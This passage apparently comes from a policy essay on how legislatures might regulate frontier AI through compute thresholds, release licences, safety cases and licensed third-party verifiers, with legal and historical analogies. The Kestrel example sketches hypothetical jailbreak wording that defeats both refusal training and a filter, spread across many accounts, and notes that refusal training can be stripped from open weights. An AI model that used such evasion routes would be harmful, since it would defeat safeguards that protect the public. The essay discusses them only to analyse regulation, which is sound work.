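The compute threshold wrongly includes A and excludes B. If crossing it only requires more tests, A's developer loses some time and money. If crossing it means a ban, the public loses A, a useful product, while B, the dangerous one, goes on sale. A compute threshold is therefore a tolerable trigger for further testing but a poor criterion for release.

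For the last row, suppose B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people if anyone can use it. The expected number of deaths is 1, well above the limit. If only fifty vetted security teams can use it, the chance might fall to 1 in 100,000 and the expected deaths to 0.01. Expected harm is therefore the only one of these measures that distinguishes a public launch from a restricted one. But a second expert might put the chance for a public launch at 1 in 20,000, which would bring the expected deaths to 0.05, within the limit. No experiment could show which expert was right.

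ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* combines two of the approaches. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and certain prohibitions would apply even to models below that threshold. For example, AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems. If one of the prohibitions described B's abilities, it would cover B regardless of its size.

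### The same skill in different hands

The official hacking test in the example cannot show whether B will help criminals or the people who defend networks. When a bank hires a security firm to break into its systems, the firm's staff take many of the same steps as a thief, but with the bank's consent.

For this reason, the capability to enter systems "without authorisation" is difficult to define as a property of a model. Any model that can break in with permission has the technical skill to break in without it. A developer can train the model to ask for proof of permission, but determined users may get around that safeguard. A law against releasing any model with that skill would have kept Mythos from the engineers who could use it to find and repair thousands of flaws.

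The law could instead regulate who gets access. It might allow vetted defenders to use a strong hacking model for six months before anyone else, so they can repair the most serious flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen versions of this approach. A statute would make it compulsory, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender and whether enough repairs had been made. ControlAI's proposed ban would also depend on official discretion, because the regulator could forbid an AI system to access outside networks "even with authorisation" if officials judged the scope unsafe.

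The balance varies by subject. Very few people outside government have a legitimate reason to design a nuclear weapon, so a law against releasing a model that can do so would deprive the public of little. Biology is harder, because vaccine research draws on some of the same knowledge as weapons work. AI research may be the hardest, because a ban on models that can accelerate it would, read literally, cover ordinary programming assistants. A court would probably infer some minimum amount of acceleration, but the legislature would have left the court to choose it.

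### Pathogens and carcinogens

Since the 1990s, United States federal law has required health officials to keep a list of dangerous biological agents, called "select agents", such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Laboratories must register before they may hold any of these agents, and since 2002 officials have had to review the list at least every two years.

The list mainly names organisms, so it is easy to apply to a natural sample but harder to apply to an engineered organism. A scientist might move the genes that make a listed virus dangerous into an unlisted one, or alter a listed virus until it is unclear whether it is still the same organism. The regulations cover some genetic material and modified forms, but in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a National Research Council committee concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict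 from a genetic sequence alone how dangerous an organism would be.

In 2004 Congress passed a criminal law on smallpox that covers any derivative of the virus containing more than 85% of its gene sequence. Virologists pointed out that related viruses, including the one used in the smallpox vaccine, are so similar that the wording might cover them. The Justice Department interpreted the definition more narrowly in a 2008 opinion. Officials therefore had to decide what the law meant even though it gave a precise figure, and virologists can measure genetic similarity far better than anyone can measure an AI system's abilities.

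The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, had a different weakness. It barred any amount of an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, so it came to forbid residues too small for anyone to detect when it was passed. Chemists at the time could typically detect a substance at a few parts per million, and later instruments could detect traces thousands of times smaller. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a parallel clause for colourings did not allow approval of Orange No. 17, even though the dye's estimated lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion.

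The clause could also make food less safe. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), another National Research Council committee found that the clause could keep new pesticides with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. An AI ban that applied only to new releases could similarly reduce safety if it blocked a well-protected model but left a weaker, poorly protected one on sale.

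Better harnesses may make an AI limit stricter in practice, as better instruments did with the Delaney Clause. But a smaller trace of a carcinogen is a smaller danger, whereas a higher score from a better harness can reveal a danger that was there all along. Lawmakers should therefore worry more that a limit based on old tests will be too loose than that improved testing will make it absurdly strict.

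### How fast can a list change?

Defenders of statutory lists reply that a legislature or agency can update them. Some updates to the two older lists were very quick, but most were not.

| What changed | First reason to act | Legal change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials listed the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | Publication of the work, 7 October 2005 | 20 October 2005 | 13 days |
| Officials listed the SARS virus | Outbreak of 2003 | October 2012 | About 9 years |
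| Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause | Better detection, from the 1960s on | 1996 | About 30 years |
| Regulators ended approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food | Their own ban on it in cosmetics because of tumours in rats, 1990 | January 2025 | About 35 years |

The case of Red No. 3 is surprising because the Delaney Clause was supposed to leave officials no choice. Officials had to reach a set decision under it, but they could still delay making that decision.

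Only the fastest of these four changes would have come in time for Astra, which OpenAI released four weeks after its first warning. With the 1918 virus, the agency could amend the list itself, did so before taking public comments, and was dealing with one well-described organism. But under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

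A statute could come closer to the fast case by naming a few capabilities and letting an expert body decide how to measure them. ControlAI would give this job to an AI Security Board. The board would be somewhat faster than a legislature, but companies could lobby it, and the statute would lose much of its promised freedom from bargaining. Congress could limit that risk by letting the board tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after giving public notice and publishing a reason, which is roughly the reverse of section 3(f).

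## How would a licence to release a model work?

A legislature that cannot describe every dangerous model in advance could forbid the release of any model until an official has examined and approved it. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes this for frontier AI and calls it "approval regulation". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the term as regulation in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

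Required testing and the power to refuse a licence reinforce each other. A drug company pays for trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its newest drugs earn the most and all of them need approval. AI developers similarly depend on new products. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms budget for fines, whereas control over market entry gives them a strong reason to comply. A refused licence would stop a launch worth billions, which a $1 million fine under S.B. 53 would hardly affect.

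### What would need permission?

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished licences to deploy a model from licences to develop one. They thought either kind was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring licences for the models of that time could be excessive. A licence could cover a particular activity or the whole company.

A few months later, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) split the process into hardware, training and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith argued that a deployment licence alone would come too late if a rival state could steal the model from a badly secured data centre during training. A legislature could instead require only a deployment licence, but refuse it to any developer whose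 training had been insecure.

ControlAI wants three licences: for training, for large data centres and for applications built on a licensed model. Its data-centre threshold, 10^17 operations per second, is low. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips can reach it, and a centre of that size would have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 operations. The data-centre licence would therefore cover many operators who could not train a frontier model by themselves.

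In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) focuses on public release. He wants a mandatory review of every frontier model, and a model that failed could not go on sale. A review that can block a release is a veto, though Sexton denies that he wants to give the government "a standing veto", since he thinks it already has one in practice. His proposal would add a known procedure for using it.

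| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | By what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment, perhaps development | A public authority, not named | Compliance with set safety standards |
| Smith | Data centres, training and deployment | The Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency | Security, rigorous testing and evidence of safe behaviour |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centres and applications | A new commission with members from both parties | Plans for reducing risk, plus a list of banned capabilities |
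| Sexton | Public release | CAISI or licensed private auditors | "Is this model safe to release?" |

### One model's application

Suppose a company has trained Kestrel, a general assistant with strong hacking ability, and wants to sell access to everyone. Suppose also that a statute prohibits releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a federal agency finds that it provides "adequate protection" against catastrophic risk. The agency has 60 days to decide.

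Training Kestrel took 3 × 10^26 operations, so the company must apply for a licence, and no official has discretion over that. A threshold based only on the amount of training would miss a small model specialised in hacking, but Sexton would also define coverage by capability. The agency would then need some discretion to call in smaller models, though a developer whose model was called in by mistake would only have to submit it for examination.

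The company then submits a safety case, which must explain how Kestrel's behaviour in laboratory tests supports a claim about the real world, for example that public release will not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The safety case breaks that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states the conditions under which they hold, so that a critic can challenge any step.

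*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or, with much more advanced systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Kestrel is too good at hacking for its developer to make the first argument, so the developer relies on outside controls.

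The model's refusal training lets through 80 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 50 of every 1,000. If the two fail independently, 4 in 1,000 get past both. If the same disguised wording works against both, as many as 50 in 1,000 get through, more than twelve times as many.

If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The company replies that it closes an account after five dangerous requests, which cuts the chance to about 2% per account. But an attacker with forty accounts can still make 200 attempts, so the safety case depends on how well the company checks its customers' identities. The agency can check the arithmetic, but it has to judge whether the safeguards fail independently and how many accounts a criminal group could open.

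Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, following the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractors had prepared it badly, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. OpenAI's safety case in September 2026 also contained a false assumption, that an agent in training could not reach the internet.

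Suppose that when the agency comes to decide, its testers have found wording that sometimes gets past both of Kestrel's safeguards, but cannot tell how often. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The company loses if it must prove that protection is adequate, but wins if the agency must prove that it is inadequate. The statute must also settle what happens if the agency does not decide within the 60 days. Automatic approval would let developers benefit from an agency's backlog, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model without giving a reason. A legislature can set rules for both points, which may matter more in practice than how it words the safety test.

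Suppose the agency approves Kestrel with conditions. It follows Sexton's idea of tiered release and requires that vetted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model 45 days before the public. Smith would also require secure storage of the weights and continuous monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers. Officials have a lot of discretion over these conditions, because a company close to its launch date will accept almost any of them.

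Companies can also easily neglect conditions once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A licence that expires unless the company meets its conditions would probably work better than a promise to meet them.

Kestrel's developer will soon update it. Under ControlAI's proposal, the agency would automatically approve a new model that is substantially similar to a licensed one and not significantly more capable. Suppose a gain is significant if it reaches five points on an official hacking test. Kestrel scored 40% when it got its licence, and four updates of four points each bring it to 56%. If the agency compares each update with the one before, it will approve all four without review. It should instead compare each update with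 the version it originally licensed.

A model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it, because users find new ways to get better results from it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested reassessing models lightly at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. ControlAI's application licence would also require companies that build on Kestrel to declare what they use it for. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies may lack the skill, money and access to test a model as thoroughly as its developer can.

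In the fourth month, a researcher publishes wording that defeats all of Kestrel's safeguards. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, normally requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency suspends a licence, but it makes an exception where public safety requires one. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a case about a racehorse trainer, the Supreme Court allowed a state to suspend a licence before any hearing but required a prompt one afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when, because the right to a fair procedure depends on that entitlement.

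The company can appeal to a court, which would normally review the agency's reasons and evidence without testing Kestrel again. But a newer model may replace Kestrel before even a quick appeal ends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and few federal appeals finish that fast. For most models the agency's decision would in effect be final, so the statute should probably provide a fast internal appeal to officials who did not make the first decision.

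### What drug approval can teach

Since 1962 American law has required a drug's maker to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works for the use on its label. Because the label names a use, the FDA has a manageable question to answer, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure in adults at a given dose with side effects that are tolerable for that purpose. A general-purpose model has no such label. Kestrel's customers will use it for tax returns, chemistry homework and network security, and no trial could cover everything they might try.

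Carpenter and Ezell list other conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulated product is a molecule, which stays the same from trial to pharmacy. Experts also know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as by damaging the liver, and have statistical methods for estimating the risk from a sample of patients. AI tests, however, mostly examine dangers somebody has already imagined. Bank regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

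Attackers widen the difference between drugs and models. A criminal will search for the one request that Kestrel's safeguards miss, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from that person. Drug trials don't have to account for a patient's body deliberately trying to make the drug fail. A failed drug is also fairly harmless in storage, whereas thieves could steal and use an unlicensed model.

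Two features of drug approval do transfer to AI models. Drug trials move from a few volunteers to larger groups, and a developer could likewise widen access to a model in stages. The FDA also knows about a clinical trial before it begins, so a company cannot easily hide a bad result. An AI developer could run a hundred tests and submit only the best ten. A duty to register each important test in advance would make that much harder, and the agency could enforce it without knowing what score is safe.

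Drug trials do not remove the regulator's discretion either. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its eleven outside advisers had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Its manufacturer abandoned it in 2024.

### What "adequate protection" means for a reactor

The imaginary statute borrowed its test from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which regulators may license a reactor only if it will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress never defined the phrase, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has spelled out what it requires in detailed regulations, and a plant that complies with them is presumed safe enough.

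In 1986 the Commission also adopted numerical goals. One is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from accidents. But the goals do not define adequate protection, which the Commission still decides by judgement.

Starting with an open phrase and gradually adding rules suits AI quite well, and Schuett and colleagues recommended this course. The engineering behind the phrase is harder to copy. A reactor stays in one place, and its designers know which pumps and valves can fail and roughly how often, so they can combine the probabilities. Kestrel's developer has no comparable figures for how often criminals will find new ways to misuse the model.

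In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" requires. If judges read the same phrase in an AI statute that way, the agency might be unable to weigh the medical research that delaying a release would hold up. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would compare benefits with risks. A legislature should choose between these approaches openly instead of copying the phrase and leaving the choice to a court.

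US regulators licensed nuclear reactors in two stages, first to build and then to operate. In 1956 they let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before anyone had shown that it could run safely, because the company would still need the second licence. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor got its operating licence, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. A developer that has spent billions on training under one licence will put similar pressure on whoever decides whether to grant the next.

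### The case against licensing

The most common objection is delay. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If a company replaced its model every 75 days, three or four successors could be ready before a review that long ended. Meanwhile, defenders would lack the new model, and the public would keep using an older one whose safeguards might be worse. Sexton accepts that agencies can be slow, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years.

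Drug regulation probably exaggerates the delay a licence would cause, because most of the time in drug approval goes on trials in patients. Computers can run many AI tests in days, and an agency could start before training ends. Astra went from its first warning to broad release in four weeks, so an official review alongside the company's own might not have added much delay. Biology is an exception, since laboratory trials can take longer than the interval between models. Mark and Scher worry more about updating the rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, and Mark and Scher doubt that this process can keep up with AI.

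Licensing can also protect the companies that already dominate. If an application costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20% for a start-up with $50 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. They also suggest rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before joining a company they regulated, so that they don't grow too close to the industry. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are few firms to watch, so the regulator may find a concentrated industry convenient.

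A licensing agency would need money to hire experts, because AI companies pay them well. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI agency would need fewer because it would have far fewer companies to examine, but an agency that cannot check a safety case will end up trusting the company that wrote it. ControlAI proposes charging the industry fees, as the FDA does. That would pay for more staff, but it would also make the agency's budget depend on the companies whose licences it may have to refuse.

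Licensing works worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the company runs Kestrel on its own computers, it can switch the model off when the agency suspends the licence. Once it has published the weights, it cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded, and users can remove the refusal training. The agency would therefore have to judge the model without its safeguards, and Kestrel would fail. For models with dangerous capabilities, a licensing law would probably amount to a ban on open release. Whether that counts against licensing depends on how dangerous the capability is.

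Foreign developers limit what any national licence can achieve. Congress could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed foreign model, but it could hardly stop individuals from downloading one. If a foreign model as capable as Kestrel were freely available, refusing Kestrel a licence would give the public little protection. A licence does the most good while the leading developers are subject to the country's laws and some way ahead of the rest.

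### How American law limits the official

Congress may leave the details of a law to an agency only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test dates from 1928 and is easy to pass. Only in 1935 did the Supreme Court strike down federal statutes for failing it. In 2001 the Court accepted an instruction to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld another broad delegation. A licensing standard of "adequate protection against catastrophic risk" would very probably pass too.

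Congress would have to authorize a licensing system for AI. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency could not base such a system on older statutes.

The agency would also have less freedom to interpret its statute than it would have had a few years ago. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Suppose the statute requires a licence for every "new" model, and the agency decides that an updated Kestrel is new. Before 2024 a court would have asked whether that reading was reasonable, but now it would decide for itself what "new" means. Congress can still expressly authorize the agency to define the word, and the court would then check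 only that the agency stayed within its authority and gave sensible reasons.

*Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, so courts can still defer more to an agency's technical findings than to its reading of the law. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Courts would probably defer in the same way to a finding that two safeguards are likely to fail together, provided the agency explained it.

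The strictest limit comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a city ordinance let officials refuse a permit for a march on grounds as vague as public welfare or good order. The Supreme Court held that a licence to speak needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Otherwise officials could refuse people whose views they disliked and give some other reason. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court had already held that the censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review in court.

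If releasing a model is speech, Kestrel's licence faces two serious First Amendment objections. The standard of "adequate protection" is clear enough for Congress to hand to an agency, but it may be too vague for a licence to speak. The safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, when *Freedman* requires the censor to bear it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that under the executive's informal reviews no one knew what would make a model safe enough to release. An agency that had only a phrase as open as "adequate protection" to apply could face the same complaint.

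The rules are looser when a licence does not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without meeting all of *Freedman*'s procedural requirements, although it still needed adequate standards for granting them. Mark and Scher think a licence for AI models would probably be upheld as this kind of administrative measure.

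### Is releasing a model speech?

No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models, and the answer may differ for different parts of a model. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They doubt it protects weights, which are machine instructions that people cannot read. They also think it probably protects text people produce with a model's help, so a law that keeps Kestrel from its users could restrict speech even if the weights are not speech.

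The closest earlier case began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the rule gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the opinion is not binding.

Recent rulings differ. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised that refusal. The case later settled (TechFreedom, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, 2026), so no higher court reviewed the point.

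In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Defense Distributed had not shown which kind its files were. A court that followed this ruling might treat Kestrel's weights as functional. The developer could answer that a model that writes essays is more expressive than a file for printing a pistol. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

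Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling on summary judgment in *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026), but the judge left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves speech. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, the judge held that the label was unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

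Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" of values and train Claude on it. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) compares the result with the wedding websites that the Supreme Court treated as pure speech in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). If a court agreed, a licence that required a change in those values would be hard to defend. A limit on a model's hacking ability has less to do with Anthropic's message, but EFF argues that restricting access to models raises the same concerns as the old controls on encryption, and that freedom of expression requires access to these tools.

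The licence application could itself cause a dispute, because it forces the developer to disclose information. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may conflict with the First Amendment, and they see California as an early test.

A cautious legislature would write its licensing law as though release were speech. It would publish the capability thresholds, set a short deadline, guarantee quick review in court and make the agency prove its case before refusing a model. These rules would protect developers from arbitrary officials but reduce safety somewhat. The agency would have to approve Kestrel whenever it could not show that the safeguards fail often enough, and its published thresholds would depend on tests like the one that gave Astra two very different scores.

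## Can outside auditors limit discretion without detailed rules?

Congress could write only the goal into law and license private specialists to judge whether each developer meets it. It would then need neither a list of tests that will soon be outdated nor an official with an open-ended veto. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, calls these specialists independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

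Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and campaigns for it, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. In the delegation model, one trustworthy test helped the lawmaker more than a well-chosen limit did, and licensing verifiers is an attempt to obtain such tests.

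The auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its own framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Which companies need a verifier

Section 5 of the Act applies to a "very large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates must also have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion needs only an annual audit against its own framework.

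The spending thresholds resemble a 2025 proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan to regulate the company rather than the model. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion, as the trigger. A company's spending is fairly stable and appears in its accounts, whereas a new training method can quickly make a compute threshold obsolete. Much of the danger also depends on the company's conduct, such as how well it protects its weights from thieves and what it does with unreleased models. An inspector who looked at one model at a time could miss this. Section 5 therefore has the IVO examine the company's governance and monitoring, and covers internal use as well as release.

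The drawback is that a small company can build a dangerous specialist model. Because the Act requires high revenue as well as high spending, it also has a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not have. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion but kept its best models in-house and earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, although outsiders see least of what such a laboratory does. Congress could drop the revenue condition without burdening start-ups, since a company with $10 billion to spend on AI can afford a verifier.

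### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the private verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The verifier would then use the approved methods to judge AI companies.

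The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if its methods become obsolete or if it loses its independence. The verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it shows that it had found the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

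That exception encourages verifiers to be candid, but also to make long lists of recommendations. A verifier that recommends 200 changes has some protection whatever goes wrong, while the developer may overlook the three that matter.

Developers would not need to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing regulations would be due in late August. If the first licence followed three months later, developers would have until late November 2028 to hire a verifier.

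### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model with strong hacking ability, is large enough to need a verifier. The developer must give the verifier timely access, on request, to the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment. It can impose only narrow security rules. The verifier reports at least every six months, and a senior partner certifies that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

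This time the verifier finds that one disguised wording gets past both of Kestrel's safeguards. It recommends retraining the filter and checking customers' identities more strictly. The Act then sets these deadlines:

| Day | What the Act requires | What happens with Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time | Both learn of the weakness |
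| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do | It will retrain the filter but rejects the identity checks, which might drive customers away |
| 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | It concludes that it is not |
| 30 | The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original assessment | Customers learn, at least in outline, that there was a weakness |

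Section 5 doesn't require anyone to publish the opinion from day 21. It also exempts assessment materials from freedom-of-information requests, which would probably keep the opinion from journalists. Customers could therefore read about the weakness without learning that the verifier considered the repair inadequate. Publishing the one-line conclusion of each opinion would help customers and reveal very little to attackers.

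Kestrel stays on sale throughout, because the Act does not make release depend on the verifier's approval. A developer releasing models as quickly as OpenAI did in the autumn could also launch two between six-monthly reports. The Act partly deals with this by letting the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time. If a verifier decides that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

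### Must the developer make the corrections?

Outside auditors probably can't limit a developer's discretion without detailed rules under the July text. The developer must describe its response to the recommendations, and it faces a fine of up to $1 million a day if it sends no description or misstates something material. But section 5 does not plainly require it to carry them out. The licensing provisions treat a developer's "failure to implement such corrective actions" as a defence for the verifier rather than as an offence by the developer.

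The Under Secretary might still rely on two phrases to make some corrections compulsory. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations", and section 3 instructs the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A developer would reply that the second phrase concerns verifiers, because they are the ones who hold licences. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the Under Secretary, and the developer would have the better argument.

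Fathom's statement supports this reading. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give the government more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. For a serious weakness that is not yet an emergency, the July text relies mainly on publicity and on the company's wish to avoid trouble with officials.

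If Congress made every recommendation binding, it would give a private body public power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it accepted a private body's role in running a telephone subsidy because the agency made the final decisions. The safer design would therefore let the verifier recommend a correction and the Under Secretary order it, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

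### What counts as adequate

The verifier has to apply the Act's test that a model's "anticipated benefits" must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", but the Act gives no method for weighing the two.

Suppose Kestrel would bring $3 billion in benefits and could cause one kind of catastrophe, which would do $100 billion in damage. Three competent verifiers estimate the chance of that catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 6%. The expected losses are then $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion, so Kestrel passes with the first verifier and fails with the other two.

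A developer can also pass the test without taking cheap precautions. By the first verifier's estimate, a safeguard that cost $20 million and halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $1 billion in expected losses. The developer could pass without it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Ordinary negligence law is stricter. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A version of Hand's formula would be a better test for the FRONTIER Act, though verifiers would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

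The Act leaves the definition of benefits just as open. If a competitor's model can do nearly everything Kestrel can, Kestrel's additional benefit might be $100 million rather than $3 billion, and all three verifiers would then fail the model. The Act doesn't say which figure to use, or whether profits for the company's shareholders can offset deaths among strangers.

The Under Secretary could settle such questions in the minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements would gradually become detailed rules, written by an official who can revise them faster than Congress could. That may well be a good arrangement, but the Act would only postpone the hardest choices.

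### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. A week later the text had not appeared, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that the revised bill would require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. The revision would also leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

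The full text will matter more than the summary, since the July version discusses corrections at length without clearly requiring them. The main questions are whether an official can order a specific correction, whether a verifier can see evidence it did not know to request, and whether the government or the developer chooses the verifier. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

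### Two Californian designs

S.B. 813, a 2025 Californian bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. The bill's early version made certification voluntary but gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by the model.

That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification without forcing them to. It would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers, because victims could lose their claims based on its judgement. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act is safer because it makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives them no such defence.

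Under A.B. 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, anyone who carried out an AI audit required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. The bill did not itself require any developer to undergo an audit. A public record of complaints would be a useful addition to federal licensing, because a licence shows only that the verifier met the minimum.

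### The certification of the 737 MAX

The United States has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of the regulator's work. Under a 2009 authorisation, selected Boeing employees checked the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing and had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

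The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when it activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

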